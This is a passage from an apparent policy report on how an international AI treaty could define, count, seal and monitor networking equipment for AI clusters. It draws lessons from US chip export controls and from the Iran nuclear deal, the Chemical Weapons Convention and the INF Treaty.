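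| Sales to states outside the treaty | Normally refused | Advanced switch chips need approval, finished switches unclear |
| Powering off | Yes, if inspectors lack assurance | Yes, as part of "AI hardware" |

The register lists chips, so it covers a switch only while the switch belongs to a cluster. An owner who moves the switch to another warehouse could argue that it is no longer associated with any chips and leave it out of the next update. The draft also bans salvaging components from decommissioned chip hardware without permission. That ban might cover the NVLink switches and adapters in a scrapped server, but the wording is unclear.

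Article II also uses bandwidth to decide which chips form a covered cluster, meaning a group with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 Gb/s in total, or if they work on the same job. Scher and colleagues chose 25 Gb/s because internet connections outside data centres are slower than that.

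This test identifies chips that need monitoring, but it places no controls on the network. A warehouse of chips would be a covered cluster even without switches, because the chips are in the same place, while a warehouse containing only switches would not be covered. The 25 Gb/s figure is also higher than newer training methods need, since DiLoCo variants can work with 1–5 Gb/s between groups of chips. If a developer used such a method to join many small groups at different sites, inspectors would have to show that the groups were working on the same job.

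Article VI restricts sales of all advanced computer chips to states outside the treaty. It counts any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better as advanced, which includes modern switch chips. But members may sell non-AI chips to one another freely, so a state that planned to leave could keep buying switch chips until it left. Lasers are probably exempt, because their makers don't use silicon processes of this kind.

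The treaty's technical body could propose better definitions later, but the United States or China could veto them. In an emergency, its director can change the size threshold for covered clusters for 30 days without waiting for approval, but the draft doesn't let the director change the list of controlled hardware in the same way.

### Which items could a treaty control?

The next table compares the main types of networking equipment and gives rough estimates of their quantities. Published cluster designs use 22 to 113 switches per 1,000 chips, so the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted would need between 0.4 and 2.3 million scale-out switches. The transceiver figure combines the 2025 shipments and the 2026 forecast given earlier.

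| Item | How specific to AI? | Rough number | Serial number | How easy to hide? | What a ban would harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVLink switches | Very | A few million switch chips | Yes, on each tray | Hard inside a rack, easy outside it | Running large models, some scientific computing |
| InfiniBand switches | Fairly | Hundreds of thousands | Yes, also readable by software | Easy | Scientific supercomputers |
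| Ethernet switches, 400 Gb/s ports or faster | Slightly | Around a million | Yes, also readable by software | Easy | Cloud services, internet traffic |
| Adapters, 400 Gb/s or faster | Fairly | About 20 million | Yes, also readable by software | Easy, but usually stored with the chips | Data storage, scientific computing |
| Transceivers, 400 Gb/s or faster | Slightly | More than 100 million | Yes, but in rewritable memory | Very easy | Cloud services, telecoms |
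| Lasers for transceivers | Slightly | Hundreds of millions | Rarely one that inspectors could read | Very easy | Telecoms, sensors |
| Fibre | Not at all | Hundreds of millions of kilometres a year | On the drum or batch | Easy | Internet and telephone access |

NVLink switches are the easiest to define, since a treaty could name the products. Controlling them separately would add little for Nvidia racks, because the switches normally go into storage with the chips. Huawei's second-tier switches are a better target for separate controls, because they serve only AI chips and have their own racks.

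InfiniBand switches would also be fairly easy to list by product, but a rule that covered only them would mainly lead states to buy Ethernet switches instead.

A switch can read a transceiver's serial number, but the number is stored in a small memory chip on the module. Resellers routinely rewrite this memory so that one company's switch will accept another company's module. Inspectors therefore could not rely on the number alone, and checking hundreds of thousands of modules by hand would take a long time. Lasers are even harder to keep track of, because the 1.6 million in the textbook cluster of 65,536 chips would probably fit in a few suitcases.

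Switches are the best items to count because each serves many AI chips, is large enough to carry a tamper-evident tag, and contains at least one switch chip that only a few companies can make.

### What happened when the US defined chips by bandwidth

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the US export control agency (BIS), restricted sales of advanced chips to China. One of its tests was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a chip needed a licence if its inputs and outputs, excluding those to ordinary working memory, had a combined speed of 600 GB/s or more and its processing speed also exceeded a limit.

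Nvidia's A100 had links of exactly 600 GB/s. Within about a month Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers, which had the same processing speed but links of 400 GB/s. It later made the H800 the same way, cutting the H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s.

Meta's Llama run shows roughly how little this cut mattered. Each chip sent about 240 GB per step over NVLink. An H100 can send that much in 0.53 seconds and an H800 in 1.2 seconds, so each step would take about 6.9 seconds on H800s instead of 6.2, or 11% longer. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Scher and colleagues estimate that this run took about 3 × 10^24 operations, three times the limit in their draft.

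In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the test because chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", according to its explanation quoted in the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. The new rule relied on total processing performance and on performance density, which is performance relative to chip area. An official said the density test was meant to stop companies from joining many small chips to get a similar result. Total processing performance does not depend on link speed, and the H100 and H800 both score 15,824, more than three times the main limit of 4,800.

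The new rule left a different gap. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's 16-bit processing speed but kept the full 900 GB/s links. In April 2025, after 18 months without a bandwidth criterion, the US government brought one back, telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two.

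Export controls on computers ran into a related problem much earlier. For more than a decade, governments ranked computers by Composite Theoretical Performance. A notice in the Federal Register (2006) explains that they replaced this measure because computer designs had changed and people were building more and more clusters from ordinary machines. A limit on each computer restrained buyers less once they could connect many smaller ones.

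A treaty that defined switches by their capacity would have a harder task than the 2022 rule, because a state can do without the fastest switches. Two 100 Gb/s links per eight-chip server could carry the traffic of a dense model like Llama, and 32-port switches of that speed have been on sale for about a decade. A limit low enough to include them would cover most of the switches in modern data centres, while a much higher limit would leave a state with equipment it could use.

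### Current controls on networking equipment

Export controls already cover some networking equipment, though none is well suited to a treaty. The US and UK lists both include equipment specially designed to combine the performance of computers through external links faster than 2 GB/s, or 16 Gb/s. Each link in a modern AI cluster is at least 25 times as fast as that. But the entry exempts passive equipment, which would include cables, and it also exempts the controllers that connect a computer to a network. Ordinary Ethernet switches probably fall outside it too, because they weren't specially designed for this purpose.

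The 2022 rule also created a category defined only by bandwidth. Berkeley Lab describes it as including any chip that moves 150 GB/s or more to and from chips other than memory. Nearly every data-centre switch chip of the past decade exceeds that, and the newest, which handles 102.4 Tb/s in each direction, moves about 170 times as much. The US government could define the category this broadly because chips in it generally didn't need a licence for ordinary civilian sales, even to China.

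For supercomputers, the same rule controlled exports according to what the buyer meant to build. KPMG says the rule defined a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of double-precision or 200 petaflops of single-precision computing capacity within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). Roughly 1,500 H100s would reach the double-precision figure. An exporter that knew a part was going into a Chinese machine of this size could need a licence, even if the part was too ordinary to need one otherwise.

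The newest US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. Its summary covers advanced semiconductors and the data centres that use them, but does not mention switches or transceivers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule controls computing equipment for data centres that provide "significant" computing capacity to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

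A treaty could use the same idea and define networking equipment by where it is. An annex could cover every switch, adapter and transceiver connected to a declared AI cluster on the day governments signed the treaty, along with the spares. Inspectors would not have to decide whether a switch was fast enough to count, and most switches in ordinary data centres would be exempt. But a new switch would be outside the definition until someone connected it to the chips, so a state preparing to leave the treaty could buy switches for its cloud business without breaking any rule.

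Any limit on new purchases would still need a measure of capacity. Manufacturers sometimes sell switches with part of their capacity locked by software, so the limit should apply to what the hardware can do. Independent testing would help to establish this. In *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security made exports of Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China conditional on tests by a third party in the United States to confirm each product's specifications.

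### Counting and sealing a known network

The best time to count networking equipment is before the owner switches it off. InfiniBand's management software keeps a list of every switch and adapter and the links between them, and Ethernet switches can list the devices directly connected to them. Inspectors could collect these lists and compare them with purchase records. They could also check some of the devices by hand, since the owner controls the software and could change its output.

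They would not need to check every device. If a fraction $f$ of the switches on the list are missing or fake, a random sample of $n$ switches will include at least one of them with probability

$$1 - (1-f)^n.$$

In the textbook cluster with 5,120 switches, inspectors who check 59 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one fake if 5% are fake. If only 1% are fake, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. They would have to switch on or open each switch they check, because an empty case can carry a genuine serial number. Sampling also cannot reveal switches that the owner never listed.

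After the count, inspectors could attach a tag across the seam of each switch's case. Opening the case or moving the tag to another one would damage the tag. Photographs of the tag would make copying harder.

Sealing whole racks would be easier than sealing individual parts. With 16 switches to a rack, the textbook cluster has 320 switch racks, and two seals on each would require 640 seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 23,000 seals would be enough for about 36 such clusters, or 2.4 million chips. Sealing the switches for ten million chips would take roughly 98,000 seals. That would be a large programme, but the seals are cheap compared with the equipment.

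If the transceivers stayed plugged into the switches, the same seals would protect most of them. Otherwise, inspectors could count the transceivers into crates and seal the crates. At 1,000 per crate, the cluster's 393,216 transceivers would need 394 crates.

Seals and tags work only on equipment that inspectors know about. To find hidden switches, inspectors would have to rely more on information from people than on satellite images. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests rewarding whistleblowers through a scheme modelled on a US financial programme, which pays 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The proposal concerns secret AI research, but a similar scheme could reward warehouse workers and equipment dealers for reporting hidden switches.

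### Auditing the manufacturers

Inspectors could also compare the number of switch chips that factories have made with the number of switches that owners have declared. Few companies design or make these chips, so inspectors would have only a few firms to audit.

Scher proposes a similar system for AI chips. Factories would show inspectors what they were making, and independent laboratories would take finished chips apart to check their performance. Inspectors could also work with Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, which sell chip-design software, to find out who was designing new chips. These companies could report new switch-chip projects too. AI chips are easier to recognise than switch chips, though, because they have large amounts of fast memory and special circuits for AI calculations. A switch chip for an AI cluster may be identical to one for an ordinary cloud service.

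Small errors in such an audit could hide a whole network. If the industry made a million fast switch chips a year and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 10,000 would be enough for almost two textbook clusters. The problem is greater for lasers. A textbook cluster uses 1.6 million of them, which is about 3% of one month's capacity in 2026. Manufacturers also normally reject some lasers during testing, so a factory could record good ones as waste.

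Existing stocks would be harder to trace than new production. AI chips are more expensive than networking gear and have fewer buyers, but Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could connect only 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. Governments could demand records that Epoch AI couldn't see, but switches often pass through assemblers and resellers, and some owners will have sold theirs before a treaty begins. Scher and colleagues suggest that international inspectors could protect business secrets by checking only small samples of chip sales records. Sampling would probably catch a company that hid a large share of its purchases, but it could easily miss one shipping container of switches.

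### Checking networks that stay in use

A state could take switches from permitted data centres to revive stored chips, so inspectors would also need to know whether those data centres had more network capacity than they needed. Counting ports alone would be misleading, because an owner can divide one 800 Gb/s port into eight ports of 100 Gb/s. A better measure is the total speed of the switch ports in use, divided by the number of AI chips. The next table estimates this ratio for four networks.

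| Network | Switch capacity per chip |
|---|---|
| Running models in 72-chip racks, one 100 Gb/s link per rack | 4 Gb/s |
| Training like Meta's, one 400 Gb/s link per eight-chip server | 150 Gb/s |
| Running a model on groups of 320 chips, one 400 Gb/s link per chip | At least 400 Gb/s |
| Textbook three-tier network, one 400 Gb/s link per chip | 2,000 Gb/s |

The difference is clear when each rack can hold a whole model. The owner of 9,216 chips in such racks could serve users with a few switches, so a declared network of 1,040 switches would need an explanation other than serving users.

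Older servers are harder to judge. DeepSeek has described running its V3 model on groups of 320 chips spread over 40 servers, with fast links between them. This use is permitted, but it needs more switch capacity per chip than a training run like Meta's, so inspectors would have to look at how the switches were connected. Eight 64-port switches with no links to the rest of the building could serve one group of 320 chips. If the same switches were also connected to a second tier of switches, the owner might be able to combine many groups for training.

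Devices attached to the cables could provide more evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes network taps, inspected by both sides, that copy the data passing between chips and check it against the work the owner has declared. Owners could add taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chips. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite two prototypes, from 2025 and 2026. Their own software would be simpler because it measures only the amount of traffic. They estimate that engineers could install it in a couple of person-weeks.

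Either method would still depend on physical inspection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin want the owner to confirm that the monitor covers every link between machines, but their prototype monitored only the main Ethernet link and the connections inside each server. A real data centre also has management networks, storage networks and unused ports. Inspectors would have to find all of these, and seal the ports that had no declared purpose, before anyone could trust the measurements.

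### The burden on AI services and ordinary data centres

Counting would be a fairly small burden on the owners of large AI clusters, because they already need records of their switches and cables to run the network. Frequent repairs would be more of a nuisance. If 1% of transceivers failed each year, the textbook cluster would need about 11 replacements a day. The draft's rule for chips, which requires 14 days' notice and individual approval for every transfer, would be unworkable for parts replaced this often. Inspectors could instead approve a stock of spares in advance and collect the broken modules every few months.

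Removing network capacity would have greater drawbacks. A company with newer racks could still serve most models, while one with eight-chip servers might have to give up the largest models or run them less efficiently. Owners would also lose some protection against faults, because spare switches and links let a data centre keep working when others fail. Scientific work such as weather simulation could also suffer, because it can need fast links among many machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test whether their limits would allow such work.

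Many data centres hold AI chips and ordinary servers in the same building, sometimes on the same switches. The draft asks owners to separate the two, which would make the network easier to inspect. But Scher and colleagues admit that this could be more trouble than monitoring all the equipment together. Where the two share switches, sealing the AI cluster's network could cut off a bank or a hospital that has nothing to do with AI. The owner would need time to move those customers to other switches before inspectors sealed the rack.

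Some owners would object to the inspections. A full map of the network shows how a company has built its cluster, and Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information. For military and intelligence data centres, the draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues concede that other states may see such exceptions as unfair. The exceptions would also let a government keep switches where inspectors could not easily count them.

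A general limit on fast networking equipment would impose the largest burden. Companies that own no AI chips, including telecom operators and most cloud providers, would need permission for routine upgrades. A rule limited to equipment from declared AI clusters would spare nearly all of them. Governments could also compensate the owners for their losses. Scher and colleagues suggest buying AI chips from their owners or offering subsidised electricity to those who move their chips into monitored facilities, and a treaty could extend these offers to switches.

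## What did earlier arms agreements do with supporting equipment?

Three earlier agreements covered equipment that a state needed to make or use weapons. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran stored its surplus centrifuges together with the pipes that joined them. The Chemical Weapons Convention required governments to destroy most of the equipment in their weapons plants. Under the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union cut up missile launchers and transport vehicles. Little of this equipment had civilian buyers, so these agreements are an imperfect guide to networking gear.

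### Iran's centrifuges and their pipework

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas to concentrate the type of uranium that reactors and bombs use. One machine concentrates it only slightly, so Iran's engineers connect about 170 of them into a cascade, in which pipes carry the gas from machine to machine. The pipes link centrifuges roughly as a network links AI chips.

In July 2015 Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed, and about 10,200 of them were enriching uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA*. The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran and six world powers agreed on that month, let Iran keep 5,060 centrifuges at its main plant in Natanz and 1,044 at Fordow, an underground site. Negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, which they defined as the time needed to produce enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, from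 2–3 months to 12. The cut in centrifuges and the limits on Iran's uranium stock both contributed to this increase.

The JCPOA's *Annex I* let Iran leave some cascades at Fordow in place, as long as they stopped spinning. At a pilot plant in Natanz, Iran had to disable one cascade by removing the rotors and injecting epoxy resin into the pipes. It had to dismantle most of the remaining surplus centrifuges and move them to Hall B, an unused part of the main Natanz plant, where the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would monitor them continuously. Pipes, valves, pressure sensors and the frequency inverters that control the motors went into storage with the centrifuges. Iran also had to remove electrical cables, control cabinets and vacuum pumps from Fordow and, in one wing, the blocks on which the centrifuges stood.

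The deal also covered spare parts and production. Iran could replace a failed centrifuge with one from storage only after the IAEA had confirmed the failure. It could resume making its oldest model, the IR-1, only if the stock of spares fell to 500. For 20 years, inspectors would count the rotor tubes and bellows, the most specialised parts of a centrifuge, and monitor the machines that made them. But the Institute for Science and International Security's *Implementation Day Report* warned that the IAEA could not check whether Iran had declared all its rotors and bellows. Inspectors would have the same difficulty checking whether an owner had declared all its network switches.

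Iran dismantled its equipment quickly. In the first four weeks it removed 4,112 IR-1 centrifuges from Natanz, or about 147 a day, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran removes centrifuges from enrichment plants*. By January 2016 it had removed more than 13,000 machines, and a year later the IAEA (2017) confirmed that Iran had cleared the remaining surplus equipment from Fordow.

Installation had been much slower. Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* reports that Iran installed about 6,000 centrifuges in its fastest year, or 16 a day. At that rate, it would need more than two years to reinstall 13,000. The Obama administration relied partly on this slow pace when it judged that Iran could keep centrifuges in storage and still have a breakout time of one year. Centrifuges spin so fast that careless installation can destroy them, which limits how much a government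 can speed up the work.

Critics thought the administration's one-year estimate of Iran's breakout time was too optimistic. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that it assumed Iran would bring no extra centrifuges into operation in that time. Destroying the surplus centrifuges would have guaranteed this, but Iran had long refused to destroy any. The Institute for Science and International Security put the breakout time at 7 to 13 months. The lower figure assumed that Iran would reinstall its more powerful IR-2m centrifuges. Iran had about 1,000 of these at the main Natanz plant before the deal, so at 16 a day it could have reinstalled them in about two months. A state with stored AI chips could likewise start by reconnecting its newest chips.

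### How Iran reversed the storage

The United States withdrew from the deal in May 2018, but Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year. It then brought equipment back in stages.

| Period | What Iran did | Where the centrifuges came from |
|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Resumed enrichment at Fordow four days after announcing it | Left in place |
| September 2019 to early 2020 | Reinstalled two cascades of 164 advanced centrifuges at the pilot plant | Storage |
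| November 2020 to April 2021 | Installed six cascades with up to 1,044 IR-2m centrifuges at the main Natanz plant | Probably mostly storage |
| 2021 to spring 2025 | Expanded to about 20,000 centrifuges, well over half of them advanced models | Mostly new production |

Iran took only days to restart the centrifuges it had left in place, but months to bring back those in storage. This fits the earlier estimate that a dismantled network takes several weeks longer to revive than one sealed with its cables connected. But it is weak evidence about how fast the work can be done, because Iran was adding cascades step by step to put pressure on other governments and could probably have gone faster. After the first IR-2m cascade started operating at the main plant, Iran took about five months to install the other five, or five to six machines a day, which is about a third of its best earlier rate.

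Stored equipment explains only the first part of the reversal. Iran had stored fewer than 2,000 advanced centrifuges, so it must have built most of the advanced machines it was using in 2025. In February 2021 Iran ended much of the extra monitoring, and inspectors lost track of how many rotors and bellows it was making. Two years later a senior US defence official said Iran's breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days. Much of that fall came from a growing stock of uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to become bomb material.

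The deal is no longer in operation. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025. Britain, France and Germany then triggered the return of UN sanctions, which took effect that September. On October 18, 2025, Iran declared that the deal's restrictions had ended.

Pipes and inverters were worth storing because centrifuges are nearly useless without them, and because export controls and sanctions made them hard for Iran to buy. These reasons apply only partly to networking gear. Unlike a single centrifuge, which can do almost nothing, a single Nvidia rack is useful without any outside network. A state could also buy switches from companies that supply ordinary data centres, whereas Iran had no comparable civilian market for centrifuge cascades.

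### Specialised and standard equipment in chemical weapons plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires governments to declare the plants that made them. These plants contained a lot of ordinary industrial equipment, so negotiators had to decide which parts were dangerous.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines two classes. Specialised equipment includes:

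- the main production line, including reactors and purification equipment, and anything else that has touched the most dangerous chemicals or would touch them if the plant ran;
- machines for filling weapons;
- other equipment that the owner designed, built or installed specially for weapons production, such as parts made of corrosion-resistant high-nickel alloys, unusual air filters and custom control panels, and the spares kept for any specialised equipment.

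Standard equipment is anything the chemical industry commonly uses that isn't on the specialised list, such as fire-fighting equipment, security cameras and ordinary production machinery.

By default, a government had to destroy both specialised and standard equipment, along with the buildings. It could keep standard equipment in two main cases. At a factory that made only the non-chemical parts of weapons, such as shell casings, it could convert the standard equipment and buildings to peaceful use. If the member states allowed it to convert a chemical weapons plant, it had to destroy all the specialised equipment and remove any special features of the buildings, but it could keep using the rest. Governments declared 97 production facilities, of which they destroyed 74 and converted 23.

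Several rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention were meant to prevent a quick return to weapons production. A government that wanted to convert a plant had to explain how it would avoid leaving a "standby" capability. The converted plant could not handle the most dangerous chemicals, and inspectors had unimpeded access for ten years. Some governments temporarily turned weapons plants into facilities for destroying weapons. For these plants, the convention set something close to a minimum breakout time, because restarting production had to take at least as long as it would in a plant that was closed and under maintenance. An AI treaty could similarly require that a permitted data centre take at least as long to convert to large-scale training as a sealed one takes to restart.

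Inspectors checked plants awaiting destruction against a detailed inventory, which had to include spare parts for specialised equipment. They attached seals that would show if anyone restarted production or removed an item. They could return up to four times a year. Governments also had to declare any weapons-making equipment they had sold or received since 1946. If an AI treaty included a similar rule for switches, inspectors could use one country's sales records to look for undeclared equipment in another.

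Specialised equipment for making chemical weapons was worth destroying because a government could not easily replace it with ordinary chemical machinery. Corrosive ingredients would damage ordinary reactors, and workers needed special enclosures to survive. For AI chips, the nearest equivalents are NVLink switches and the separate switches in Huawei's scale-up network, but a state that lost them could still do much of the work over Ethernet.

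The Convention also classified equipment by whether it had touched certain chemicals. The rule suggested earlier, covering any switch connected to a declared AI cluster, would work similarly. But while a reactor used to make nerve agent can carry chemical traces, training traffic leaves no physical mark to distinguish a switch from one that has carried video calls, so inspectors would have to rely on tags and records.

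### Launchers and support equipment under the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By May 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles. They also had to eliminate the launchers. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* lists 845 Soviet and 283 American launchers for the missile types in service.

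The INF Treaty defined support equipment as "unique" vehicles and other movable equipment for the missiles it banned, and listed the items for each model. For the SS-20, the most important Soviet missile, the list included launch canisters, transport vehicles and the fixed shelters that housed the launchers. It did not include general-purpose trucks or radios. The Soviet Union had a lighter obligation for the propellant tanks of its old SS-4 missiles, which it only had to remove from the launch sites.

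The INF Treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) specified how workers should destroy each item. They had to cut most launcher parts in two away from the joints, so that nobody could bolt the pieces together again. The Americans also cut their launcher vehicles in half. The Soviets kept most of the SS-20 vehicle, but had to remove and cut up the launching mechanism and saw at least 78 centimetres off the rear of the chassis. A treaty could treat switches similarly by requiring the destruction of the switch chips and allowing the power supplies, fans and cases to be reused.

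The two governments checked the process as follows:

1. They exchanged lists of every missile, launcher and piece of support equipment, with locations, and updated them every six months.
2. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect, inspectors visited the declared bases and most support facilities to check the numbers.
3. The owner gave at least 30 days' notice before destroying anything. An inspector from the other side recorded the type and number of items immediately beforehand, and both sides signed a report afterwards.
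4. The owner demolished fixed shelters on the spot and left the remains visible to satellites for six months, or until inspectors had visited.
5. Each side could make up to 185 further inspections over 13 years, most of them at short notice.

The INF Treaty required a large effort for a fairly small number of objects. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* counts 133 Soviet and 34 American sites. Missiles also had to leave their bases in complete units, together with their launchers and support equipment, which made it harder to hold back a working set.

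Destroying launchers was worthwhile partly because it protected against hidden missiles. A mobile missile is of little use without a launcher, and a launcher is a large vehicle that armies can't buy commercially. Networking controls could offer similar protection against hidden AI chips, since a state with 100,000 undeclared chips would still need switches to connect them. The protection would be much weaker, though, because a few hundred ordinary switches might be enough, and these are easy to hide.

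The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty exempted nuclear warheads and guidance systems, which either side could remove before destroying a missile. The White House's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message* (1988) explains that destroying them would be pointless unless the treaty also banned the production of new ones, and that such a ban would be extremely hard to verify because warheads are so small. It adds that the United States wanted to keep the nuclear material.

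The first two reasons apply well to transceivers, which are small and would stay in production. But the INF Treaty was meant to eliminate missiles permanently, while networking controls could be useful even if they only delayed the chips' return to use.

The INF Treaty banned the production of new missiles and launchers and the possession of old ones. Its most difficult case was the Soviet SS-25, a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory in Votkinsk for 13 years and watched every truck that left. Inspectors at the gates of a switch factory could count the switches leaving, but they would not know which ones were going to AI clusters.

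The INF Treaty failed because of a new missile. The United States withdrew in August 2019 after accusing Russia of fielding a cruise missile, the 9M729, with a range above 500 kilometres. Russia said the range was 480 kilometres. The dispute did not involve the launchers destroyed before 1991, and as in Iran after 2021, new production was the greater problem.

### Civilian sales and new product generations

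The networking industry is far larger than any of the industries these agreements controlled. Iran stored about 13,000 centrifuges, and the INF launchers numbered just over 1,100. One large AI cluster can contain hundreds of thousands of transceivers, and factories make tens of millions a year. Inspectors could not follow each new transceiver as they followed Iran's centrifuge rotors.

Civilian demand also makes a production limit more disruptive. Iran could accept a rule that tied new IR-1 centrifuges to the number that broke, because it had no other lawful use for extra machines under the deal. A similar rule for Ethernet switches would stop telecom operators and cloud companies from expanding. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly note that AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, while the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use. The Chemical Weapons Convention did cover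 ordinary industrial equipment, but only inside a limited number of declared weapons plants.

Switches change quickly, so a treaty that listed them by model, as the INF Treaty listed missiles, would need frequent updates. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the Convention's inspection rules from 1997 still largely work because chemical weapons have changed little, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. The INF Treaty covered future missiles by their range, but the dispute over the 9M729's range shows that compliance can then depend on a measurement close to the limit. US officials had a similar problem when Nvidia designed chips to stay just below their bandwidth threshold.

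The Iran deal dealt with new models in another way. For ten years, Iran needed approval from a commission of the deal's members before it could build a prototype of a new type of centrifuge for mechanical testing. This was workable for one country with one enrichment programme, but Broadcom, Nvidia and Huawei design switches for customers around the world and would have strong commercial reasons to oppose a similar veto.

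Newer equipment would also make a stored network less important. Iran's stored IR-1 centrifuges mattered less once it could build models that enriched uranium several times as fast. Similarly, a state might replace thousands of sealed switches with a few hundred newer ones. But if the newer switches did not support the old servers, the original network could be the only one that worked with the chips.
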